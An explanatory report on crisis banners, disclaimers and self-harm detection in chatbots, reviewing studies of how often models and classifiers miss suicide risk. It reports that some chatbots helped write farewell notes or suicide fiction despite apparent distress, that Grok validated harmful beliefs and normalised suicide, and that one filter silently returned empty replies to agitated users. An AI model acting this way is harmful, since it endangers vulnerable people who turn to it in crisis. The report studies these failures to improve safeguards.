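# Warnings and disclaimers in chatbots for users at risk of self-harm, and whether users notice and act on them

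## What do chatbots show to users who may harm themselves, and why?

People often talk to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their unhappiness, and some of them are thinking about suicide or injuring themselves. The companies behind the chatbots respond to this risk with short messages: a notice that the chatbot is not a clinician, a reminder that it is a machine, a suggestion to take a break, or the number of a crisis line. Most of these messages are meant to direct users to human help. Others have a narrower purpose, such as keeping users from trusting the chatbot too much.

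### Suicidal ideation, self-harm and crisis lines

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with intent or a plan. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without the intention to die. Clinicians call self-harm without that intention non-suicidal self-injury, and some people turn to it for relief from acute emotional pain. It is distinct from suicidal behaviour, but the two often occur in the same person. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, treats the two together, partly because AI systems have trouble working out a person's precise intent.

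Nobody, including clinicians, can predict a suicide with any certainty, and a person can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz cite Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, such as an earlier attempt, but most AI systems have no access to that history. A chatbot company therefore has to rely mainly on what people type to decide whom to warn.

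A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service where trained people help those in distress. The main one in the United States is 988, and the charity Samaritans runs one in Britain. Many crisis lines follow a routine called "question, persuade, refer", in which the helper asks directly about thoughts of suicide, persuades the person to accept help, and tells them where to get it. Some lines call the emergency services if the helper judges the danger imminent, so some people avoid crisis lines for fear of the police or an involuntary hospital stay.

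### The kinds of message

A standing disclaimer is a fixed notice shown to every user and meant to set expectations, such as a line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes or is not a clinician. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, a randomised experiment using written scenarios, examines how warnings of this sort affect whether people's trust is well calibrated, whether they risk relying on the chatbot too much, and whether they seek professional help. Showing a standing disclaimer doesn't require identifying who is at risk, so it also reaches people who hide their distress, but nearly everyone who sees it doesn't need it.

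The not-human reminder is a message, often repeated at intervals, that the user is talking to a machine. It matters most for companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations, and some laws now require it. General chatbots have it too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with cues that consistently identify it as AI. OpenAI places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A teenager whom the system wrongly classifies as an adult would not get this version.

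Break reminders suggest stepping away after a long session. OpenAI had added them to ChatGPT by October 2025, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company describes their purpose as encouraging healthy technology habits, which is a different aim from preventing suicide. Because session length triggers the reminders, they reach heavy users whether or not those users are distressed, and someone who writes a single desperate message will probably never see one.

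A referral is any advice to contact a person or service outside the chat, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a friend. When a referral is part of the chatbot's reply, the model writes it because the company has trained it to do so. The model can fit the wording to what the user has just said, but it may also misjudge the situation or leave the referral out.

A crisis banner is a box with crisis resources that the product shows when a detection system flags the conversation, regardless of what the chatbot replies. The detection system is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, in this case by whether it shows signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Anthropic, for instance, runs one for Claude. Only users whom the classifier flags see the banner, including some who are in no danger, so it does not reach any at-risk users the classifier misses.

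A chatbot may refuse to give information that someone could use to harm themselves, mainly to keep that information out of reach. It usually refers the user to help as well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a model that refuses, turns to a safer response and shows local crisis resources. Many people in distress never ask for such information, so a refusal doesn't reach them.

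Companies combine these messages, but they differ on how much the chatbot should continue to say after it detects a risk. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the published policies of six AI companies as of February 2026 and found that most provided crisis resources. Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect users to those resources without continuing the conversation, while ChatGPT also offered sympathy and simple calming exercises.

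One argument for ending the conversation is that the more a chatbot says to a person in crisis, the more it can get wrong. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026) warns that safeguards can weaken during long interactions. But Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting the conversation off may amount to abandoning someone at the worst moment. They add that a phone number is no substitute for a safety plan, the written list of warning signs, coping strategies and contacts that a clinician draws up with a patient. They also cite research on "warm handoffs", in which one provider personally connects the patient to the next. For adolescents with depression and anxiety, these worked significantly better than electronic referrals. The research concerns handoffs between human providers, so it supports the argument only by analogy, but it gives a reason to doubt that displaying a number is enough.

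The disagreement matters because companies do little beyond showing the messages. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that was passing self-harm cases to the police or connecting users directly to human support. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a partial exception. Adult ChatGPT users can name a trusted contact, who must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring flags a serious concern about self-harm, trained staff review the case. If they agree, OpenAI sends the contact a brief notification that includes none of the chat's content. OpenAI tries to complete the review in under an hour, but the feature can help only users who set it up beforehand.

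### From search results to chatbots

Other technology companies showed crisis numbers before chatbot companies did. Search engines have offered one in response to searches about suicide for more than a decade, and social networks have tried their own versions. In a trial on Tumblr, a blogging network, researchers offered a short self-help programme to people who searched for terms related to self-harm or suicide, and it reduced self-hatred. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes that trial but reports that the overwhelming majority of technological responses to a mental health crisis still refer people to a crisis line.

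By their reading of earlier research, crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who call, but few people use them when they are offered without regard to the person's situation. Chatbot companies adopted this practice when its weakness was already known.

A chatbot may receive an account of someone's life over weeks, which gives it far more to go on than the few words a search engine receives. But many users turn to chatbots because human help was missing or unwelcome, so referring them to human help means recommending what they could not get or were avoiding. Ajmani and colleagues collected written testimony from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Common reasons included lack of access to professionals and fear of burdening other people. The group was small and recruited largely through a mental health charity, so the study cannot establish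 how common those reasons are more widely. People with lived experience who advise Samaritans gave similar reasons: chatbots are private, always available and feel less judgmental, while therapy is expensive and waiting lists in Britain's National Health Service are very long.

The chatbot's recommendation may still be the only such recommendation these users receive. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a national survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, found that 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told no one about it. Some will have talked to somebody about the underlying problem, but parents and doctors who do not know about the chatbot cannot ask what it said.

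### How many people are at risk

In the most widely cited estimate, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Using a looser criterion, OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

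OpenAI warned that both figures might change materially as its methods improved, and that a system sensitive enough to find a useful share of these rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* dropped the word "potential" when it reported that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent", which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. The estimate also misses anyone at risk who gave no explicit sign.

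No newer estimate of the share has replaced it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but not the share at risk. If that share had stayed the same, the number of at-risk users would have grown to about 1.35 million.

Conversations about mental health in general are more common, though how much more depends on the definition. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Under a narrow definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. Under a broad definition, which required only some mental health content, 4.90% did, 23 times as many. The broad figure is unreliable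 because, when the researchers compared the classifier with human judges on 370 conversations, it wrongly flagged about 5% of those unrelated to mental health. If that error rate held for the whole collection, false positives alone could produce a figure close to 4.90%.

Surveys give far larger figures for emotional use of chatbots than conversation logs do, because surveys count people who have ever used a chatbot this way, while logs count how often it happens. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in a psychology journal, which found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a large sample of ChatGPT conversations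 from 2024 and 2025, in which only 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection. Both findings can be true, since a person who occasionally asks a chatbot for comfort may use it every day for other tasks.

### The chain from detection to help

A crisis banner helps only if the detection system flags the risk, the product then shows a message, and the user notices it, understands it and acts on it. The help it points to must also work. In the Goldberg-Huxley model, a similar model from psychiatry, people pass through a series of filters between first distress and treatment, and each filter holds some of them back.

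Because each step works only on the people who got through the one before, the shares multiply:

people helped = people at risk × detected × shown × noticed × understood × acted × helped

The table uses an example of 1,000 people at risk. All its percentages are invented to show the arithmetic, and none is an estimate of how any chatbot performs.

| Step | Share who get through (invented) | People remaining |
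|---|---|---|
| The system detects the risk | 80% | 800 |
| The product shows a message | 90% | 720 |
| The user notices it | 70% | 504 |
| The user understands it | 90% | 454 |
| The user acts on it | 50% | 227 |
| The help works | 70% | 159 |

No single step seems to fail badly, but the safeguard helps only 159 of the 1,000 people. If 10% acted on the message instead of 50%, it would help 32. Perfect detection, with the other rates in the table unchanged, would raise the number helped to only 198.

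Real losses are unlikely to be this independent. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts for fear of being sent to hospital is hard to detect and, because of the same fear, less likely to call a crisis line. Better detection might therefore add mostly people who will not act on the message. The calculation also overstates the message's effect, because it counts everyone who gets help after seeing it, including some who would have called anyway.

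OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its systems have failed to block some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. A disclaimer always shown to every user doesn't depend on detection, but by OpenAI's figures it would go to more than 600 other users for each one who shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Alerting a trusted contact lets someone else act if the user ignores the message, but the system still has to detect the risk first.

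Studies also measure different steps in the chain, which affects how to read their results. A company that reports how many banners it displayed has measured only the first step. Click-through, meaning that someone followed a link to help, is closer to action, but a person can open a crisis line's page and leave without contacting anyone. The crisis line's records can show that contact took place, but finding out whether it helped requires following up with the person afterwards.

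## How does a chatbot detect signs of self-harm, and how often does it miss them?

A chatbot product can detect signs of self-harm in two ways. The model that writes the replies may detect the risk and refer the user to help in its answer, or a separate classifier may flag the conversation and trigger a crisis banner. Either can fail while the other works, and most published tests cover only one of them.

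### Two systems reading one conversation

Claude has both routes. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes how it prepares the model for these conversations. Claude's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation, includes guidance on sensitive subjects. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding answers the company considers appropriate. It bases that judgment on people's feedback about how Claude should act and on data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character.

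A model trained this way produces only a reply, with no separate output for risk. Anyone checking whether it detected the danger has to judge from the reply.

The classifier is a smaller model that scans the conversation as it happens. Such a classifier usually scores the text, and the product shows the banner if the score passes a threshold the company has chosen. Anthropic's classifier flags possible suicidal ideation and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm.

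The replying model and the classifier can disagree because they do different jobs. The model has to respond to everything the user asked for and can express concern by degrees, while the classifier has to reduce the same text to a yes or a no. A novelist writing a suicide scene may get a banner next to a reply that only continues the scene. Someone who mentions a wish to be dead in the middle of a long question about insomnia may get a careful reply and no banner, because the rest of the text keeps the score below the threshold. The banner alone therefore doesn't show whether the model detected the risk or replied well.

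### Why most flags are false alarms

Explicit signs of suicidal planning are rare among users as a whole, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags people who are not at risk. If 0.15% of 1,000,000 users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate, that is 1,500 people. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented) would correctly flag 1,350 people and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 9,985 of the other 998,500 users, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

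In general, if p is the share of users at risk, c the share of them that the classifier catches, and f the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags:

share of flags that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

The false-alarm rate matters most here because it applies to the many users who are not at risk. Even if the classifier caught all 1,500 at-risk users, the share of correct flags would rise only to 13%. At a catch rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14% for half of the flags to be correct.

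A false-alarm rate of 1% may not be too pessimistic. The classifier McBain and colleagues used had a rate of about 5%, although it covered a much wider category than suicide risk. A chatbot also scans each user's conversations repeatedly. If someone had ten conversations in a week, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. The share of people shown an unneeded banner would be lower, because most people never set off the classifier by mistake, while some, such as crime writers, do so repeatedly.

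Some of these false alarms may still reach people who could use help. OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs, so in the example, a user who hints at real distress counts as "not at risk" and flagging them counts as a false alarm.

### Where to set the threshold

A company can lower the threshold to miss fewer people, but then it shows more banners to people who don't need them. The next table compares three thresholds for the same 1,000,000 users, again using invented catch and false-alarm rates.

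| Threshold | At-risk users caught | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Low (catches 98%, wrongly flags 5%) | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 300 more people and adds about 30 false alarms for each of them. Lowering it from middle to low catches another 120 people and adds about 333 false alarms for each.

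Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page for users, states that Anthropic would rather offer support that someone doesn't need than miss a person who could use it. Users can dismiss the banner, and their choice doesn't affect their account. After the banner appears, it isn't shown again for about two hours, which limits how often false alarms can bother the same person.

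This preference is reasonable for a banner, since 333 unneeded banners seem acceptable if one more reaches a person in danger. But detecting that someone is in danger doesn't guarantee that the banner will help them. If only one in ten people acted on it, there would be about 3,330 false alarms for each additional person who acted. The count also leaves out slower harms, such as users learning to ignore the banner or avoid the subject.

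The same preference would be hard to defend if the product alerted a relative or the police instead of displaying a box, because 97% of alerts at the low threshold would be wrong. In OpenAI's trusted-contact feature, staff review acts as a second, higher threshold for alerting the contact.

Anthropic's December 2025 post gives scores for Claude's replies but no catch rate or false-alarm rate for its classifier. Without these rates, outsiders cannot judge the downsides of the company's preference in practice.

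### The banner in ChatGPT Health

Lowering a threshold works only if the classifier gives higher scores to people at greater risk. The best-known independent test of a crisis banner suggests that ChatGPT Health's classifier didn't. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested this health version of ChatGPT within days of its launch in January 2026. The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, mainly studied how urgently it told people to seek care. They wrote 60 short descriptions of patients and ran each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played the symptoms down. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear medical emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough.

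Two of Ramaswamy and colleagues' original scenarios involved suicidal ideation. In one of them, the banner linking to the 988 crisis line behaved so oddly that the team wrote five more. Each of the seven scenarios had two versions, one with objective findings such as laboratory results and one without. This gave 14 vignettes, for which the team's supplement lists 224 responses.

| Scenario | Patient identifies a method | Banners, with test results | Banners, without test results |
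|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First-ever suicidal thoughts, acute stress | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after losing a job | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant failed | No | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts while drinking | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
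| Passive wish to be dead, worsening depression | No | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses, or 18%, and ten of the 14 vignettes never triggered it. In the first scenario, adding normal laboratory results removed the banner from every response, although what the patient wrote about suicide stayed the same. In the antidepressant scenario, adding test results made the banner more frequent. No simple rule, such as "reassuring results suppress the banner", fits both scenarios.

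Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted relative to severity, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) repeats that description for the press. The counts support it only weakly. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not. That gap is small, and 23 of those 25 banners came from a single scenario. The counts show much more clearly that the banner did not follow risk in either direction. This is a serious fault in itself, because clinicians treat an identified method as a sign of more immediate danger.

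In all 32 responses to the patient in the first scenario, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, whether or not the banner appeared. When the message included laboratory results, however, it told the patient in one explanation that the results were normal and didn't point to a medical cause for the thoughts. This was true, but it was an odd point to emphasise to a patient who had just described how they might die.

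OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study doesn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold. In NBC News' *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*, the company added that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and that only a limited number of users had access to ChatGPT Health. It also said ChatGPT Health should refer people who express suicidal intent to 988, as ChatGPT does.

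The objection has some force, because each test was a single message that required a short explanation, a letter for the level of urgency and a confidence score. ChatGPT Health was told to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a replication that used the original vignettes but varied the wording and answer format, and argues that the format accounts for part of the measured failure. But the replication scored the urgency of the advice, so it is more relevant to the triage results than to the banner. A person who names a method in the first message should see a crisis line immediately, whatever later questions might reveal. Sharing medical test results is also an ordinary use of a product that invites people to connect their medical records.

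Ramaswamy went further than the paper when he told the Guardian that such a safeguard is arguably more dangerous than none, because nobody can predict when it will fail. Medical Brief's *ChatGPT Health fails to ID emergencies* (2026) reprinted his remarks. His conclusion would follow if users or OpenAI relied on the banner, but a person in crisis who has never heard of it is no worse off if it sometimes appears than if it never does. The tests ran from 9 to 11 January 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the system since.

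Another product's filter reacted far more often to agitation than to suicide planning. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test by the company Scale AI, sent simulated crisis conversations to 25 models. One model, as served by its provider, returned no text in 7.5% of them. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user's agitation escalated but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Making the filter more sensitive would probably block replies to many more agitated users before it caught most of those planning suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would have scored every empty reply as a success.

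### Open statements, hints and fiction

Results from tests of chatbots' replies range from almost no misses to frequent failure. Much of the difference comes from how openly the simulated user discloses the risk. An earlier study led by Ryan McBain, which PsyPost reported, found that chatbots agreed with experts on questions of very low or very high risk but varied widely on those in between.

Newer models show a similar weakness. The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and ran them with six major models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reported in May 2026 that the models generally handled explicit risk well but did worse when the signs were subtle. Mpathic earns money by advising AI companies on this problem, so it has an interest in finding room for improvement, but groups with different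 funding have found much the same.

When a hint is ambiguous, a chatbot can ask directly about suicidal thoughts, as a clinician can, whereas a classifier can only score what the user has already written. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots ask, as part of a check on VERA-MH, an automated safety test. They simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns between three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3) and artificial users with different levels of risk and openness. Three clinicians rated each conversation, giving 270 ratings on each aspect of safety.

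In 4 of the 270 ratings (1.5%), the clinicians marked the chatbot as having failed to recognise risk. In 144 (53.3%), they marked it as having failed to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Chatbots often responded to a sign of distress without establishing how serious it was, so the 1.5% figure alone makes detection look better than it is. Both rates are slightly too low, because the 270 ratings include conversations in which the user showed no risk.

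The study mainly aimed to find out whether a language model can rate chatbot replies in place of clinicians. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the automated judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. That is good enough to compare chatbots cheaply and often, but less reassuring for rare dangerous replies. Depending on the model used as judge, the automated rating caught between 77% and 85% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

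Clinicians also found the artificial users' way of communicating only "somewhat realistic", and the users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' specifications in only 36.5% of ratings. If artificial users hint at these thoughts less subtly than real people do, VERA-MH will miss some important chatbot failures. All the researchers and raters worked for Spring Health, a mental health company.

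Requests for fiction and other tasks create a different difficulty, because chatbots are built to fulfil requests. The San Francisco non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models, using anonymised patterns from real chats, supplied by OpenAI and Anthropic, to make the artificial users more lifelike. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were too willing to help with creative writing about suicide, farewell notes and similar requests, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, the same reply both recommended support and supplied the troubling material, so it would pass a test that looks only for a referral.

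Anthropic's classifier carries the opposite risk because it flags fiction along with personal statements. It will flag some novelists, but it doesn't have to identify which stories are really about their authors.

### One message or many

In Anthropic's scores from December 2025, Claude models did worse in conversations of several turns than on single messages, and the gap between older and newer models was wider. When a single message made a clear and dangerous request, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 98.7%, Haiku 4.5 99.3% and the older Opus 4.1 97.2%. In conversations of several turns, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.1 in 56%.

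The two tests differed in their standards as well as their length. The longer one also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, which is a higher standard than answering one dangerous request safely. In another test, Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations that users had shared as feedback, starting from the middle as if they had written the earlier replies. Older models had written those replies, and some were poor. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%.

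Those models are now old, and the most recent comparison that includes a newer Claude model comes from outside the company. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 20-turn conversations between Claude Sonnet 5 and simulated users. Claude fully recognised the risk in all conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in 76.7% of those with users who had a plan. GPT-5.5 did so in 98.3% and 100%, respectively.

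The drop for Claude looks alarming, since recognition should be easiest when the danger is explicit, but part of it may come from the scoring. A conversation normally counted as fully recognised if the chatbot matched the seriousness of the risk in at least 60% of the turns where risk was present. But missing a single turn about planning or attempting suicide reduced the conversation to "partially recognised", and conversations at the planning stage contain far more such turns. This rule makes clinical sense, but it means that conversations at the two stages were held to different standards.

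Rein and colleagues also found that models scored lower in conversations than in single exchanges, satisfying 74.2% of the weighted criteria when the user sent one message and 68.5% when the user sent several. They could not explain the difference, and the longer scenarios may have been harder. Clinicians tried to mark the turn at which a reply became unsafe, but their labels agreed hardly better than chance, so the researchers withdrew that part of the analysis.

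Nearly all of these multi-turn conversations had only three user messages. To study longer ones, the same researchers collected 20 transcripts of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to get one small Google model to give unsafe replies. The testers succeeded at least once in 18 of them. Because they were trying to make the model fail, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary long conversations go wrong, but it shows that a model that behaves well in a short test may not do so in a longer conversation.

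*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk. A test of detection might count this as a success because the model responded to those signs, but clinical best practice is to keep the person talking.

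### What counts as a miss

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME on 9 October 2026, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. This description matches DistressBench, which appeared the same month and whose most striking figure needs careful reading.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. For each conversation, they also revised a language model's draft list of criteria for a good reply. Three language models then judged whether each reply met the criteria. In 35.3% of the conversations where a tested model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources, such as naming the specific service the situation called for. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

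Most replies that missed a criterion still offered some help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies more closely and found that 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service, and that 94.5% of the conversations contained some route to human help. Applying the remaining 5.5% to the 35.3% means that about 2% of the conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis offered no human help. The figure rises to about 6% when only the final reply is counted, because models sometimes gave a referral early on and did not repeat it.

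Whether 35% or 2% is the better measure of failure depends on what a user needs. Once chatbots have recognised the danger, they almost always provide a crisis number, but they fail much more often to give a referral that suits the person's situation. Bentley and colleagues used a standard in between, and clinicians faulted the chatbot in 15.2% of ratings for giving no specific, valid round-the-clock crisis resource.

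Recognition is also hard to define. The median model met 82.5% of the recognition criteria in DistressBench, but clinicians agreed least on this aspect. They differed over whether a reply must name the distress or can show through its content that the model has detected it. Clinicians could therefore disagree about whether a gentle reply that never mentions suicide should pass.

The models' average score barely rose with the danger, from 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm to 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

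### Bare models and consumer apps

Many of these tests send messages directly to the model, without the rest of the product. Anthropic ran its December 2025 tests without Claude's system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, and DistressBench gave every model the same instruction to be a helpful assistant. Neither included a crisis banner. A user who receives a poor reply in the real product may still see a banner, so these results can understate how well the whole safeguard works.

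An app can also make a model behave worse. Liao and colleagues, who work at Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research non-profit FAR.AI, tested the public versions of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They created six simulated people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each in one version with suicidal thoughts and another with a plan. Across 960 conversations of 20 turns, the general chatbots fully recognised the risk 92.7% of the time and the companion apps 49.4%. Crisis-referral coverage was 82.9% for the general chatbots and 5.4% for the companion apps.

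One language model judged the transcripts behind these figures, which may leave out banners that an app displayed beside the chat. The users were also localised to Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, which could have affected some products more than others. Even so, scoring alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The study cannot show whether the gap comes from the apps' instructions, the training of their models or some other design choice.

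On Character.AI, the researchers tested a best friend, a therapist and a bullying character. Across these characters, the chatbot fully recognised the risk in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, but in 16.7% to 28.3% of conversations with users who had a plan. The stricter rule for planning turns probably explains some of this drop too.

Recognising the risk didn't reliably lead to a safe reply. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or presenting suicide as normal.

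## Where are warnings placed in the chat, and do users notice them?

A chatbot company's main options for showing a warning are a notice at sign-up, a fixed line near the text box, a sentence in the reply, a banner beside the conversation and a pop-up that the user must close. These differ in how much they interrupt the user and how soon they reach someone who reveals a risk. For example, a user may see a sign-up notice a year before a crisis, while a banner can appear seconds after they send a desperate message.

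### Notices at sign-up

A sign-up notice appears once, and users must accept it to continue, but they can do so with one click and without reading it. Anthropic, for example, requires new Claude users to affirm that they are 18 or over. Other notices are in the terms of service. Robert Hart's *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, published in The Verge in December 2025, quotes the chief executive of the companion app Replika as saying that its terms and in-product disclaimers make clear it cannot provide crisis support. Someone who downloads the app for company has little reason to look for that warning and probably won't remember it months later.

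People rarely read privacy policies in full, so Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) used eye-tracking to compare one long scrolling policy with sections that open on a click, with and without short previews.

Reading the notice may not be enough either. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which people worked with an AI that sometimes misclassified things. The researchers told some participants at the start to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice, and gave the others information only. The instruction helped in one experiment and made no difference in another, and performance was slightly worse with it in the other two. Chatbot users have a harder task than these participants, because months may pass between the notice and the conversation in which it matters.

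### The line under the text box

The best-known standing disclaimer is ChatGPT's: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." An earlier version warned that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts. In 2023 a lawyer submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and some commentators said he should have read the warning on every page. Willison (2023) called that warning clearly inadequate in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* and argued for tips within the conversation.

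A fixed line stays in place however long the chat gets. It doesn't interrupt, so users can miss it while reading the reply, and regular users have seen it so often that they have little reason to look again. ChatGPT's line is also about accuracy, so a user in distress who reads it learns nothing about where to find help.

Character.AI's disclaimer has a different purpose, which is to remind users that the AI is not a real person. *Community Safety Updates* (2024) announced a revised version of it in every chat, along with a notification after an hour-long session. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes tests of five of the platform's most-used generic "therapist" or "psychiatrist" characters. The names of these characters suggest that the user is talking to a clinician, even though the disclaimer on the same screen says otherwise. The disclaimer never changes,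 while the character answers every message and so has far more opportunity to persuade the user.

### Do standing disclaimers change what people do?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's warning on 186 fourth-year medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. For each of three ambiguous cases, students chose between two possible diagnoses, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT in favor of the one they had rejected. One randomly chosen group saw the warning displayed prominently with this feedback, and the rest did not. Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

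The trial's title slightly overstates its result. The students took so little of the AI's advice that a warning could hardly have reduced it further. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of switching with a warning runs from about half to more than two and a half times the odds without one. The trial shows no sign that the warning works, but it provides little evidence about people who trust a chatbot deeply.

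In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to solve difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong, and then answered again. Some also saw a persistent disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice. Of the three measures tested, only the disclaimer helped people both follow good advice and reject bad advice, and only on the logic questions. In general, the measures made people rely less on the AI whether it was right or wrong.

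This side effect matters for users at risk because they have to trust a referral enough to follow it. A standing disclaimer works by lowering trust in what the chatbot writes, and if it made someone discount the whole reply, they would also discount the advice to call a crisis line. No study has tested this in people thinking about suicide, but a stronger disclaimer may not always be safer.

Some disclaimers may even raise trust. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific text attributed to AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference, but disclaimers describing either the AI's strengths or its limitations led people to rate the text as more credible. One participant in a small survey by Todkar (2026), *The Transparency Trap*, said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its own limitations, which may explain the effect.

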